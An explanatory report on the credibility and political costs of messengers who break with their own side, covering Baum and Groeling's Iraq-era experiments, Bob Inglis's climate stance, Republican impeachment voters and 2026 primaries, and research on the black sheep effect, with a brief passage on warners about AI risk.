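# Messengers who break with their own side: what it costs them and how their surprise value fades

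## Why a warning from an unexpected speaker carries weight

Walter Jones, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, supported the 2003 invasion of Iraq so strongly that he wanted the House cafeterias to call their French fries "freedom fries" (Los Angeles Times, *Walter Jones, ‘freedom fries’ congressman who became Iraq War critic*, 2019). He later became one of the first Republicans to turn against the war (Chapelboro, *Rep. Walter Jones Jr. of North Carolina Dies on 76th Birthday*), even though his district included the Marine base Camp Lejeune.

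Most listeners learned little from a Democrat's speech against the war because they expected it, but they learned more from one by Jones. Political scientists and psychologists have studied this difference under several names, so this report uses the following terms. A speaker's *own side* is the party, movement, profession or company that an audience thinks the speaker belongs to (psychologists say "in-group"). A *dissenter* is a member who publicly takes a position that their own side rejects, and the word implies neither praise nor blame. A *counter-stereotypical messenger* is a speaker whose message is the opposite of what an audience expects from someone in their group. *Surprise value* is the extra weight an audience gives a message because it did not expect it from that speaker.

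A messenger can defy expectations without dissenting much from their own side. In *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023) made a 27-second advertisement from Fox News interviews in which Donald Trump recommended the COVID-19 vaccine, and paid just under $100,000 to show it on YouTube in October 2021. They chose Trump and Fox because both had long questioned how serious the pandemic was. But Trump was hard to expel because he led his own side, a protection that Jones, an ordinary congressman, did not have.

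### Three audiences for one statement

Anyone who breaks with their own side speaks to at least three audiences at once: their own side, the opposing side, and people committed to neither. Baum and Groeling (2008), in *Crossing the Water's Edge*, argue that credibility arises from the combination of sender, receiver and message rather than from the speaker alone, so the same sentence can seem more credible coming from that speaker to one listener and less credible to another.

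Republican voters had reason to trust Jones, since he presumably wanted what they wanted, but he was also attacking their president in wartime. *Redefining Loyalty* (2026) summarises psychological research showing that groups judge a member more favourably the more loyal and typical the member seems, and the more they expect the member's support in future. Public dissent puts all three in doubt. Democrats mostly agreed with Jones already, so he had few minds to change there, though he was useful to quote. Uncommitted voters had no loyalty for him to offend, so the surprise could have its full effect on them, provided they knew he was a Republican from a military district and therefore did not expect his criticism.

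The vaccine advertisement's effect seems to have depended on its audience. Larsen and colleagues randomly assigned whole counties to see it or not, and estimated that it led to about 103 extra vaccinations in the average treated county. That estimate is shaky (the one-tailed p-value was 0.097, and the lower end of the 90 percent range was about two vaccinations per county). All the counties leaned towards Trump, but the effect was larger where his support was below the median of 69.4 percent than in his strongholds. Survey experiments on similar messages found worse results for partisan messengers. In *Endorsements vs. information*, endorsements from partisan figures often lowered people's intention to get vaccinated, and Trump's endorsement moved different groups in different directions.

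### Costly credibility

Suppose a Republican senator praises a Republican president's war. The praise helps his party, so he would offer it if the war were going well and very probably if it were going badly, and a listener learns almost nothing from it. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Now suppose the senator says the war is failing. That hurts his party, and he would have little reason to say it if the war were going well, so the listener can infer that he probably knows or believes something that outweighs the damage. The theory of *costly credibility* holds that audiences reason in roughly this way, believing criticism of one's own side because making it hurts the speaker or the side.

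The "or" in that definition matters because either kind of harm can occur without the other. The harm to Senator Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut was personal. After supporting President George W. Bush on Iraq, he lost the 2006 Democratic primary (the election in which a party's voters choose its candidate) to Ned Lamont, a political novice. Lieberman had been the party's vice-presidential nominee in 2000 and had held his seat for 18 years. In an exit poll, more than three quarters of the primary voters disapproved of the decision to go to war, and 60 percent of those who disapproved chose Lamont.

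Other dissenters gain publicity while damaging their party. In *Journalists' Incentives and Media Coverage of Elite Foreign Policy Evaluations*, Groeling and Baum (2009) checked which remarks the evening news picked up from interviews that members of Congress gave on the television networks' Sunday morning political shows between 1980 and 2003. The evening news heavily over-represented criticism of a president by his own party. In *When Politicians Attack*, Groeling counts stories of strife inside the governing party among the most credible and damaging that a party can face. So a rank-and-file member who wants to be on television has a motive to attack a president of his own party, and a listener who suspects that motive has a reason to give the criticism less weight.

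Ordinary citizens, at least, may also overestimate how harshly their own side would treat them for dissenting. Spelman, Elnakouri and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change*, asked American partisans how fellow partisans would treat them if they moved away from the party's usual view on an issue such as abortion or gun control, and compared the answers with how fellow partisans actually reacted. Across ten studies with 4,535 participants, people expected considerably harsher treatment than they would have received (the average gap was 0.87 standard deviations). Most of these exchanges were between pairs of strangers, whose situation differs greatly from that of a senator facing a primary electorate. Still, people who expected more rejection were also more likely to keep quiet. If that holds generally, public dissent is rarer than private disagreement,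 which makes it more surprising when somebody does speak.

### The test on Bush and the Iraq War

The most direct early test of costly credibility is by Matthew Baum, a political scientist at Harvard, and Tim Groeling, who studies political communication at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Baum and Groeling (2008), in *Shot by the Messenger*, start from two reasons a listener might have for believing a politician. The listener may share the politician's party and assume that the two of them want the same things. Or the statement may hurt the politician's own party. With a Republican in the White House, the two reasons combine like this:

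| Statement about a Republican president | Republican listener | Independent listener | Democratic listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism from a Republican | Shared party and cost | Cost | Cost |
| Praise from a Democrat | Cost | Cost | Shared party and cost |
| Praise from a Republican | Shared party | Neither | Neither |
| Criticism from a Democrat | Neither | Neither | Shared party |

Under this theory, dissenters should be most persuasive to their own side. A Republican critic, for example, should do the most damage among Republicans, who have both reasons to believe him. Later experiments, including those in *How Do Partisans Navigate Elite Intra-group Dissent?* (Filindra and Harbridge-Yong, 2020), contradict this prediction.

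Baum and Groeling extended the reasoning to news outlets. Criticism of a Republican president should carry more weight on a channel that viewers consider conservative, and praise should carry more weight on one they consider liberal, because the channel seems to be going against its own leanings.

The experiment ran online between spring 2006 and winter 2007 with 1,610 UCLA students, who received modest extra credit. A little over half were Democrats, about a fifth were Republicans, and the rest were independents or supporters of smaller parties. Each student watched a video news report about the National Security Agency's domestic spying scandal and then read a web report on the war in Iraq. The reports came in eight versions, with either Republican or Democratic members of Congress praising or criticising Bush under a CNN or Fox logo. The students then rated Bush's handling of national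 security on a five-point scale from strong disapproval to strong approval.

Real footage of Democrats praising Bush was so scarce that the researchers took some remarks out of context and passed off the Republican senator Charles Grassley as the Democrat Herb Kohl. Few viewers outside their home states would have recognised either man. The videos therefore differed in more than the speaker's party. The web reports changed only the names and kept the wording of the praise and the criticism the same.

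Independents provide the clearest test of whether messages have more effect when they go against the speaker's own party, since they share a party with neither speaker. Among them, the probability of disapproving of Bush was about 14 percentage points lower after praise from Democrats than after criticism from Republicans, and the probability of approving was about 8 points higher. When the messages suited the speaker's party (criticism from Democrats, praise from Republicans), the difference between praise and criticism was small and statistically insignificant.

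Republican students who saw fellow Republicans criticise Bush were about 12 points more likely to disapprove of him, and about 10 points less likely to approve, than those who saw Democrats criticise him. This comparison comes closest to a dissenter addressing their own side, but it is one of the weaker results in the study. Both differences were significant only at the lenient 10 percent level, and fewer than ninety of the 343 Republicans in the sample, on average, saw each combination of party and message. Among Democrats, whether the critics were Republicans or Democrats made no significant difference. Only about 10 percent of them approved of Bush on national security to begin with, so criticism from either party could not lower their approval much.

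The 14-point figure for independents is the gap between the effects of two opposing messages, each from speakers who broke with their own party. Every group of students received a message, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap came from the Republican critics and how much from the Democratic admirers.

The largest effect came from the channels. Disapproval of Bush was 47 percent among students who saw praise on a network they considered liberal and 77 percent among those who saw criticism on a network they considered conservative. When the praise came from a network they considered conservative and the criticism from one they considered liberal, the gap was 7 points and not statistically significant. Students were also more likely to complain of bias when a story suited what they took to be the channel's politics. The predicted share who objected to the balance of a critical story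 was 34 percent on a network they considered liberal and 22 percent on one they considered conservative; for favourable stories, the shares were 18 and 35 percent.

To test whether the pattern held outside a classroom, Baum and Groeling used a national Pew Research Center survey from June 2005 to compare people who got most of their news from CNN with people who got it from Fox. A separate content analysis had found that 38 percent of Fox's war stories were overwhelmingly positive, compared with 20 percent of CNN's. Among Republicans, 81 percent of Fox viewers believed the war was going well, compared with 57 percent of CNN viewers. The relation reversed among Democrats, with only 24 percent of Fox viewers believing the war was going well, compared with 52 percent of CNN viewers. This is what one would expect if Democrats dismissed good news from Fox as self-serving.

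People choose their own channels, which could produce such gaps without any persuasion. Baum and Groeling reply that the Democrats who watched Fox were somewhat more conservative than those who watched CNN, so self-selection by ideology should have made the Fox viewers more optimistic about the war. This is a good reply, but it rests on 46 Fox-watching Democrats. The survey is also evidence only about outlets, not about politicians who dissent.

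Baum and Groeling noticed that speaking against one's own interest mattered more clearly for news organisations than for politicians, and suggested that the public may put less weight on the word of people seeking office. This is a serious limitation for a theory of dissenters, because the 30-point effect was for television channels, and Fox, unlike a Republican politician, does not have to win a primary after it airs a critical story. The students were also young and politically attentive, although variants of the experiment gave similar results at eight universities between 1999 and 2007. The study supports the claim that a message against interest can move opinion more than an expected one, at least in the minutes after people see it. The reported results do not cover what the students thought of the Republican critics afterwards, or whether they still regarded them as proper Republicans.

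### A credit that using it can destroy

A dissenter's words surprise people because the dissenter belongs to a side that denies them, and saying them can end that membership. Lamont complained that Lieberman "takes away from the Democratic voice", which already treats him as someone speaking for the other party. Lieberman kept his seat, but he ran as an independent. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who accepted the science of climate change, lost his primary in 2010. After such a defeat the speaker can point to a real sacrifice, which ought to make the earlier statements more believable, but everybody now expects the next one because it comes from a former member.

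An audience can reach the same point without an election by deciding that the dissenter was never a real member. It then stops treating the dissenter's sacrifice as evidence. A listener who believes that Jones was a closet liberal all along thinks he sacrificed nothing by giving his speech and was just telling his true friends what they like to hear.

The surprise also fades as more people join the dissenter. The first Republican to oppose the war was news. By the tenth, listeners had begun to expect some Republicans to oppose it, so they learned less about the war from another speech than they had from the first. Most dissenters want others to follow them, even though each follower makes the next one less surprising.

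The same difficulty faces people who warn about *AI risk*, the possibility that advanced AI causes catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. Much of their audience is self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development ends in human extinction or severe disempowerment was already 50 percent when they arrived, and it was 70 percent when they left. American conservatives and current or former employees of AI companies might reach people who would never attend such an event. Many listeners associate the conservative movement with free markets and dislike of regulation. The employees have made their living from the technology they warn about, though some still own shares in those companies,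 which makes it harder to judge what they give up by speaking out.

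## What happened to politicians who broke with their party

Politicians' losses from dissent are easier to measure than employees' losses because election results are public. It is harder to tell which of a politician's positions voters were punishing, as Bob Inglis's defeat in 2010 shows.

### Bob Inglis

Inglis represented Greenville and Spartanburg, a conservative part of South Carolina, from 1993 to 1999 and again from 2005 to 2011. For his first six years in Congress, he called climate change nonsense. He recalled in Carnegie Council's *Free-Enterprise Solutions to Climate Change, with Bob Inglis* (2017) that all he knew about it was that Al Gore was for it.

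He then kept a promise to limit his terms, narrowly lost a race for the Senate and went back to practising property law. When he ran for the House again in 2004, his eldest child had just turned 18 and told him to clean up his act on the environment. On a later trip to Antarctica with the House Science Committee, he saw evidence from ice cores that carbon dioxide had risen with the Industrial Revolution and that temperature had moved almost in step with it. On another committee trip, to the Great Barrier Reef, he snorkelled with Scott Heron, an Australian climate scientist in whom he recognised his own religious outlook, and came home wanting to be like him.

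Inglis's Raise Wages, Cut Carbon Act of 2009 would have taxed carbon and returned all the money through payments to taxpayers or cuts in other taxes. The tax would also have applied to imports, so that American manufacturers were not at a disadvantage. Inglis considered this perfectly conservative, and he liked to point out that in 1979 the economist Milton Friedman had recommended taxing pollution.

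Four Republicans ran against him in the primary of 8 June 2010. The strongest was Trey Gowdy, a local prosecutor backed by the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that had begun the year before. Gowdy led him by 39 percent to 28, according to Kiplinger's *Next Incumbent to Go*. Because nobody had won a majority, the two men met in a runoff on 22 June, which Gowdy won by 71 percent to 29.

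Inglis has campaigned for free-market climate policy ever since, mainly through a group of conservatives called republicEn.org. In 2015 the John F. Kennedy Library Foundation gave him its Profile in Courage Award. Kennedy's grandson Jack Schlossberg presented it and praised Inglis's decision "to sacrifice his political career", according to WBUR's *Ex-U.S. Rep. Inglis Gets JFK Courage Award For Climate Stance* (2015).

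### Did climate cost him the seat?

Inglis came to believe that his position on climate change had done him the most damage. Lehman (2010), in *GOPers Learn the Perils of Being 'Politically Incorrect' on Climate*, interviewed him that November. Inglis mentioned his opposition to President Bush's troop surge in Iraq and his support for Bush's bank bailout, among other offences, but said that "the most enduring heresy was just saying that climate change was real." In August, however, The Christian Science Monitor had reported him saying that he was doomed by his refusal to go along with conspiracy theories about President Obama, such as the claim that Obama was born abroad.

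Journalists who covered the race gave climate a smaller part. Kiplinger called Inglis's 2008 vote for the bailout his "biggest sin" and listed climate among the lesser ones, along with the surge and his vote to reprimand Joe Wilson, a fellow South Carolina Republican who had shouted "You lie!" at Obama during an address to Congress. Fox News did not mention climate in its report, which said that his challengers had attacked the bailout vote and that he had angered activists by telling them to turn off the television commentator Glenn Beck. Roll Call's *Gowdy Crushes Inglis in S.C. Runoff* attributed Gowdy's win to his portrayal of Inglis as a Washington insider who had become too moderate, and reported that Inglis's environmental work had "occasionally" angered conservatives.

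Inglis fairly easily beat a primary challenger in 2008 who thought him vulnerable over Iraq and the environment, so neither his surge vote nor his general views on the environment were enough to defeat him that year. By 2010 he had also voted for the bailout, introduced the carbon tax bill, reprimanded Wilson and quarrelled with Beck's admirers, all during a deep recession. The carbon tax could have made the difference, but so could any of the others.

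There is a reasonable argument for Inglis's version. The bailout was a Republican president's policy, so supporting it did not look like joining the Democrats. Climate was Gore's cause, and Inglis thinks taking it up made him look as if he had "betrayed the tribe". His party had also moved away from him on the issue. In early 2008 Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, appeared with the Democratic Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, in an advertisement calling for action on climate change. Inglis says Gingrich, Mitt Romney and John Boehner had all reversed themselves by the end of that year. Holding the same opinion was therefore a bigger break with the party in 2010 than in the 2008 primary.

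The size of Inglis's defeat counts against any explanation with only one cause. He was 21 points short of half the vote, so climate alone could explain the loss only if more than a fifth of the runoff voters turned against him over climate and would otherwise have supported him despite the bailout and everything else. Only a good survey of those voters could settle it. Climate seems likely to have contributed to the defeat, and he quite possibly would have lost without it.

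Later accounts of Inglis's defeat often left out the other causes. The award announcement, which Future of Capitalism (2015) quoted, said only that he lost "due in part" to his change of position on climate, and KPBS (2015) wrote "among other things". By the time of the ceremony, his loss was being described as the sacrifice of a career. WHYY's *Climate change candor* says "Bye bye, career" immediately after reporting that Inglis had said climate change was real and that humans caused it.

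Inglis lost by 42 points despite a lifetime rating of 93 percent from the American Conservative Union, which scores members of Congress on how conservatively they vote. A record of loyalty, then, is not always enough to protect a politician who breaks with the party. How often this happens to Republicans who accept climate science cannot be determined from one case, nor can what would have happened to Inglis if he had kept quiet about it. Both questions require looking at other Republicans who took a similar risk.

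### The eight who voted for the climate bill

On 26 June 2009 the House passed the American Clean Energy and Security Act, usually called Waxman–Markey after its two sponsors. It would have put a federal cap on greenhouse gas emissions. The vote was 219 to 212, as Scientific American's *Rebel Republicans break rank to back House climate bill* reported. The bill needed the votes of eight Republicans to pass, and Inglis was not among them.

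The reaction was fierce. Grist (2009) described how conservative broadcasters and bloggers attacked the eight, and how Tea Party organisers set up a website that gave them five days to change their votes or face a campaign to remove them. This is what happened to them by the end of 2010:

| Republican | Outcome |
|---|---|
| John McHugh, New York | Left the House to become Obama's Secretary of the Army, a post Obama had chosen him for before the vote |
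| Mark Kirk, Illinois | Won the Republican primary for the Senate, then the seat |
| Mike Castle, Delaware | Lost the Republican primary for the Senate to Christine O'Donnell |
| Mary Bono Mack, California | Won her House primary with 71 percent and kept her seat |
| Leonard Lance, New Jersey | Beat three Tea Party candidates with 56 percent and kept his seat |
| Frank LoBiondo, New Jersey | Beat two Tea Party candidates with 75 percent and kept his seat |
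| Chris Smith, New Jersey | Beat a Tea Party candidate by two to one and kept his seat |
| Dave Reichert, Washington | Got through his House primary and kept his seat |

Most of the figures on primaries come from Inside Climate News' *Thriving Political Careers for GOP's Turncoat "Cap and Tax 8"*, published in summer 2010. It predicted that Castle would easily win his September primary, but he lost to O'Donnell, who then lost the general election to a Democrat. Still, all five who ran again for the House won their primaries that year, despite the same voter anger that ended Inglis's career. Bono Mack, Kirk and Lance eventually lost their seats, but to Democrats.

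So a vote for climate legislation was not enough to end a Republican's career in 2010. The same vote might still have hurt a Republican in Greenville, since the eight Republicans who cast it were not a random sample of the party. Reichert's district contained Microsoft's headquarters and was drifting towards the Democrats. In a leaked recording, he told local party officials that he had cast some of his environmental votes to keep environmentalists from running against him. For a member in that position, voting with his party may have been the riskier choice.

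Reichert's vote hurt his party, which lost a close fight over the bill, but it may have helped him in his district. Listeners who knew the district had less reason to see the vote as a sign of strong conviction than those who knew only that he was a Republican.

### The ten who voted to impeach Trump

In January 2021, a week after Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol, ten House Republicans voted to impeach him. They are a better group for measuring punishment because they all cast the same vote on the same day, and Trump spent the next year and a half trying to remove most of them.

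Washington Examiner's *Final tally* (2022) followed them through the next elections. Anthony Gonzalez, John Katko, Adam Kinzinger and Fred Upton did not run again. Four others lost their primaries to challengers whom Trump had endorsed, and two returned to Congress. The six who ran fared as follows:

| Republican | Type of primary | Did Trump endorse a challenger? | Primary result |
|---|---|---|---|
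| Liz Cheney, Wyoming | Republican | Yes | Lost |
| Tom Rice, South Carolina | Republican | Yes | Lost by about 25 points |
| Peter Meijer, Michigan | Republican | Yes | Lost by nearly 4 points |
| Jaime Herrera Beutler, Washington | Top-two | Yes | Lost by half a point |
| Dan Newhouse, Washington | Top-two | Yes | Advanced |
| David Valadao, California | Top-two | No | Advanced |

Besides casting her vote, Cheney served as vice-chair of the House committee that investigated the attack. House Republicans had removed her from their third-highest leadership post.

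In a top-two primary, all the candidates appear on one ballot and the two with the most votes go on to the general election, whatever their party. This should help a dissenter, who can replace lost Republican votes with votes from independents and Democrats. Both survivors came from states with this system, and no dissenter won a Republican primary.

But six people is a small sample. If the two survivors had been picked at random from the six, both would have come from top-two states one time in five. Valadao also had advantages unrelated to the rules. Joe Biden had won his district by 10 points, and Kevin McCarthy, the House Republican leader, reportedly urged Trump to stay out of the race.

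The closest comparison is in Washington, where Newhouse and Herrera Beutler represented neighbouring districts, voted the same way, and faced Trump-backed opponents under the same rules. Newhouse advanced and Herrera Beutler did not. In her district a Democrat, Marie Perez, came first, leaving one place for the Republicans. NPR (2022) noted that Joe Kent took it even though another right-wing candidate had split the vote against Herrera Beutler. So a top-two primary can help a dissenter, but when Democrats unite behind one candidate, it may work much like a Republican primary with some extra voters.

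Punishing these politicians hurt the party too. Democrats won the general elections for Meijer's and Herrera Beutler's seats. Valadao kept his seat until he lost the November 2026 general election, according to CBS News' *House Republican David Valadao, who voted for Trump's impeachment, loses reelection* (2026).

### Louisiana changes its rules

The Senate acquitted Trump after the House impeached him, but seven Republican senators voted to convict. *Louisiana senator who voted to convict Trump loses Republican primary* (Gringlas, 2026) describes what happened to them. Four retired, including Romney, whose approval among Republicans had fallen. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska won re-election in 2022 with the help of her state's nonpartisan primary. Susan Collins of Maine had no primary challenger in 2026 because even Trump's allies thought she was the party's best hope of holding the seat.

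The seventh was Bill Cassidy, a doctor and two-term senator from Louisiana. His state had traditionally used a "jungle" primary, in which voters of every party chose from the same list. Before his 2026 race, Republican officials replaced it with party primaries. Registered Democrats could not vote in the Republican one, but voters without a party could. According to Louisiana Illuminator's *Incumbent Bill Cassidy knocked out in Louisiana’s GOP US Senate primary* (2026), Governor Jeff Landry, an ally of Trump, led the change to deprive Cassidy of votes from outside the party.

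Cassidy came third on 16 May with nearly 25 percent. Julia Letlow, whom Trump had endorsed before she declared her candidacy, received nearly 45 percent and won the runoff in June. A reporter on NPR Illinois (2026) guessed that the new rules had contributed a good deal to the defeat, though nobody knows how many Democrats would have voted for Cassidy. Louisiana politicians evidently thought the type of primary mattered, since they changed it. Still, more than five years after the vote to convict, three quarters of voters in the primary chose somebody else.

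Cassidy had used those years to make amends. He stressed that he could work with Trump, and he cast the crucial vote to advance Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s nomination as health secretary despite deep reservations about Kennedy's views on vaccines. Beaumont and Brook (2026) reported in *U.S. Rep. Julia Letlow, endorsed by Trump, wins the GOP primary* that he spent a year trying to keep Trump from going after him. He still lost. A retired sheriff's deputy told Gringlas that he probably wouldn't trust someone again once that person had crossed him.

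### The other primaries of 2026

Thomas Massie of Kentucky, who had broken with his party repeatedly rather than in a single vote, lost three days after Cassidy. The Washington Examiner's *Cassidy loses shot at reelection as Louisiana Senate race heads to runoff* describes him as an unreliable vote in the House who had annoyed the White House by pressing the issue of the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Trump backed Ed Gallrein, a former Navy SEAL, who beat Massie by 54.9 percent to 45.1. Kochi (2026) reported in *Trump-backed Kentucky Republican wins Massie House seat* that Gallrein won the seat in November.

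Massie lost what KOTA's *10 House incumbent lawmakers who saw their 2026 re-election bids end* (2026) described as reportedly the most expensive House primary in history. He still won 45 percent of Republican primary voters, far more than Inglis's 29 percent, although a president of his own party opposed him. Senator John Cornyn of Texas and five Indiana state senators also lost to challengers endorsed by Trump. Several Indiana Republicans had refused to redraw the state's congressional map to help the party.

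Primary defeats remained rare, however. By mid-August only three House Republicans had lost one, compared with seven Democrats. The three Republicans were Massie, Dan Crenshaw of Texas and Andy Ogles of Tennessee. Crenshaw was the only Texas House Republican seeking re-election without Trump's endorsement, but Trump had not endorsed his opponent before the primary either. Ogles lost despite having Trump's endorsement. Both Crenshaw and Ogles also faced new district boundaries.

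Trump's candidates for governor also lost primaries in Iowa and Georgia in June. Outsiders beat the party establishment's favourites in both states, so these races provide little evidence about what happens to dissenters. But they suggest that many Republican voters can ignore an endorsement, which makes it harder to attribute the defeats of Cassidy and Massie to Trump's endorsements alone. Some of the voters who rejected them presumably had their own reasons to be angry.

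Broadcasters and activists threatened the Waxman–Markey Republicans in 2009, but the challengers in most of the eight races were weak. Trump could find a credible opponent, endorse that person early and keep attention on the offence for years. Opposition from someone with that kind of power may matter as much to a dissenter as how many voters disagree. The cases of Collins and Valadao show that even such a person may hold back when the party would struggle to keep the seat without the dissenter.

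### How much dissent voters tolerate

Most voters are forgiving of a politician who breaks with the party when the alternative is a candidate from the other party. In *The Limits of Partisan Loyalty*, Mummolo, Peterson and Westwood (2019) showed people pairs of invented candidates and asked which they preferred. The researchers assigned each candidate's party and positions at random to estimate how much each feature mattered, a design called a conjoint experiment.

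In the first study, in July 2016, 3,074 people each judged seven pairs of candidates. The candidates took positions on the issues that polls showed mattered most to voters that year, such as repealing Obamacare and banning immigration by Muslims. When the two candidates came from opposing parties, sharing the respondent's party raised a candidate's chance of winning the respondent's support by 35 percentage points. Agreeing with the respondent on three issues instead of none raised it by 33 points.

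Respondents chose their own party's candidate 88 percent of the time when they agreed with that candidate on everything. With up to three disagreements, they were still more likely than not to choose that candidate. With four, the average respondent was more likely to defect, but still chose the party's candidate 45 percent of the time.

A second study of 1,439 people in March 2018 found the same threshold for issues that sharply divide the parties, such as abortion and assault rifles. Less divisive issues, such as tariffs on Chinese goods or Interior Department spending, mattered much less. A candidate who disagreed with the respondent on all four less divisive issues, but none of the divisive ones, still won 74 percent of the time.

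The real threshold may be higher than four, because the experiments may understate how loyal voters are. In a further test, the researchers gave both candidates the standard positions of their parties, and 78 percent of partisans chose their own party's candidate, compared with about 88 percent in the 2016 congressional elections.

These results fit the Inglis case well because he lost in a primary. He had won the 2008 general election by 23 points in a safely Republican district, and if he had reached the ballot in November 2010, he would probably have beaten the Democrat despite his dissent. But both candidates in a Republican primary are Republicans, so the 35-point advantage disappears, and voters can punish a dissenter without helping the other party. The researchers also collected 10,778 comparisons between candidates of the same party, which resemble a primary much more closely, but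 excluded them because they were studying choices between parties.

They also counted disagreements with the respondent's own opinion, which may differ from the party line. A Republican who breaks with the leadership but agrees with local Republicans on the issue faces no such penalty. That probably helped Lance and his New Jersey colleagues, whose opponents' attacks on the climate bill did not catch on there.

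### Celebrated losers and quiet departures

People who judge the risk of dissent from famous defeats will overestimate it because they overlook the politicians who survived. Inglis has received an award, appeared in the film *Merchants of Doubt* and a television series, and given TED talks about political courage, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Bob Inglis*. Hardly anybody tells the story of Lance, who beat three Tea Party candidates after voting for a much larger climate bill.

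Losing office may also have hurt these politicians less than it appears. Inglis lost his seat in Congress, which he presumably valued, but the defeat also helped him become a full-time advocate with a good story about sacrifice. A politician who expected such a second career would have less to fear from losing a primary. Nothing suggests that Inglis planned this, but a suspicious listener might be wary of a politician who dissents when already close to retirement.

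A list of defeats leaves out politicians who may have retired to avoid losing. Four of the ten House Republicans who voted to impeach Trump retired, as did four of the seven Republican senators who voted to convict him. If none of the four House members left because of the vote, four of the six who ran were punished with defeat. If all four left to avoid defeat, eight of the ten lost their seats because of the vote. The true number is probably somewhere in between, since politicians retire for many reasons and seldom admit that they expected to lose.

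Two Republicans who clashed with Trump decided to leave Congress without having lost a primary. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed Trump's main tax and spending bill over its cuts to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. After Trump attacked him, Tillis announced that he would not run again. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, once among Trump's most devoted supporters in the House, resigned after falling out with him.

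Tillis then became one of Trump's most outspoken Republican critics in Congress, and held up his nominee to lead the Federal Reserve until the administration dropped an investigation of the current chair. His remaining time in office therefore helped his cause. But primary voters could not punish him for what he said after his announcement. If people find criticism more credible when the critic risks punishment for it, his later criticism should persuade them less than his vote against the bill did.

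The hardest effect of party punishment to measure is the dissent it suppresses. If Inglis remembers correctly, Gingrich, Romney and Boehner all accepted climate science in early 2008 but had changed their position by the end of the year, so none of them lost a primary over it. Cassidy tried to make up for one vote with others, including one for a health secretary he distrusted. Members who never dissented leave even less evidence. Some of them may have overestimated the danger. The citizens Spelman and colleagues studied expected harsher treatment from their own side than they would have received, and a Republican who knows what happened to Inglis but has never heard of Lance could easily make the same mistake.

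## How group members judge their own dissenters

Election results seldom show how much dissent contributed to a defeat. In an experiment, researchers can hold everything else constant and change only who the dissenter is. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1980s, though most are about misbehaviour rather than political dissent. Their best-known result is now in some doubt.

### The black sheep effect

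In 1988 the psychologists José Marques, Vincent Yzerbyt and Jacques-Philippe Leyens reported that people can judge a member of their own group who breaks its norms more harshly than an outsider who does the same thing. They called this the *black sheep effect*. It was unexpected because, according to the leading theory of the time, people draw part of their self-esteem from their groups and therefore favour fellow members.

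In one experiment, Belgian students rated a likeable or unlikeable person who was either Belgian or North African. They rated the likeable Belgian above the likeable North African, but the unlikeable Belgian below the unlikeable North African.

Marques (1988), in *Categorização social, identidade social e homogeneidade de outgroup*, describes an experiment based on the Heysel stadium disaster in Brussels in May 1985, when supporters of an English football club started a disturbance in which about 40 people died. The researchers asked Belgian students to imagine that the culprits had been either Belgians or Germans. Students were harsher on the Belgian hooligans than on the German ones, even if they knew little about football. This counted against the rival explanation that people simply hold more extreme opinions about things they know well.

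A further experiment varied whose norm the person had broken. When the norm applied to both groups, students judged deviants from their own group and the other group about equally. The black sheep effect appeared only when the norm belonged to their own group. This result matters most for political dissent, because a Republican who supports a carbon tax breaks a norm that Democrats aren't expected to keep.

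### Why a member might be more threatening than an outsider

A member who behaves badly may embarrass the whole group, while an outsider who does the same doesn't harm its reputation. In *Protecting the Ingroup*, Coull, Yzerbyt and colleagues (2001) give the example of two Christians at a conference where everybody else is Muslim. If one behaves like a fool, the other may worry about what people will think of Christians, and may describe him so negatively that others might doubt he is really a Christian. The researchers call this symbolic exclusion. On this account, judging a fellow member harshly is an indirect way of favouring one's own group.

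Marques and others later built these ideas into a theory called *subjective group dynamics*. According to this theory, people want their group to compare well with other groups and its members to uphold the same norms. A member who breaks those norms threatens them in a way that an outsider cannot, because he seems to show that a person can belong to the group without following them. The theory also predicts that people will welcome an outsider who endorses their norms. If so, a party should be especially fond of converts from the other side.

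If people are protecting their group, those who care about it most should be the harshest. Coull and colleagues tested this on 63 psychology students, who read about four psychotherapists while a tape played facts about Andorra. Three were admirable, and the fourth interrupted his patients and mixed up their records. Students who identified strongly with psychologists judged the bad therapist more severely than other students did. They also did worse on questions about Andorra, apparently because they had put more effort into thinking about the therapist. The sample was small, and the study included no bad outsider for comparison.

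Four experiments in *When black sheep make us think* (2013) support part of this account. People processed information about a deviant more carefully when he belonged to their own group, and judged him more favourably when the researchers made careful processing difficult. Some of the harshness may therefore come from closer attention rather than a wish to protect the group. Party members follow their party's internal quarrels closely, so they may know a dissenter's offences in more detail than those of anyone on the other side.

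### Six experiments that found no difference

Many of the early experiments were very small. One from 1998 divided 37 participants among four groups, about nine in each. Small studies produce erratic results, and if researchers mostly publish the striking ones, the published effects will be larger than the true effect.

*Group Membership and Deviance Punishment* (Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues, 2023) therefore reports six larger experiments in France and the United States, with 1,132 participants in all. Each used a short description of somebody behaving badly and varied whether that person belonged to the participant's own group.

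Three of the vignettes described a brawl between basketball fans at the 2016 Olympics. American participants read that either American fans or foreign ones (Australians in two experiments, Russians in the third) had started it. They then rated how warmly they felt towards the culprits, how much they blamed them and how severely they would punish them, and set a fine of up to $1,000.

The French experiments were about attitudes and personality. In one, students read hostile remarks about gay people from either a 21-year-old or a 50-year-old. In another, French adults judged a French or Belgian person who said they rarely changed their opinions, even after discussion. The last experiment used the same self-description but attributed it to either a 21-year-old student or a 50-year-old employee.

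None of the six experiments showed a significant difference. The combined effect was d = -0.01, where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from -0.07 to 0.06.

That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation appears to treat several ratings by the same participant as separate results. Counting each of the 1,132 people only once would give an interval of roughly -0.13 to 0.11, which would still exclude anything but a small effect in situations like these.

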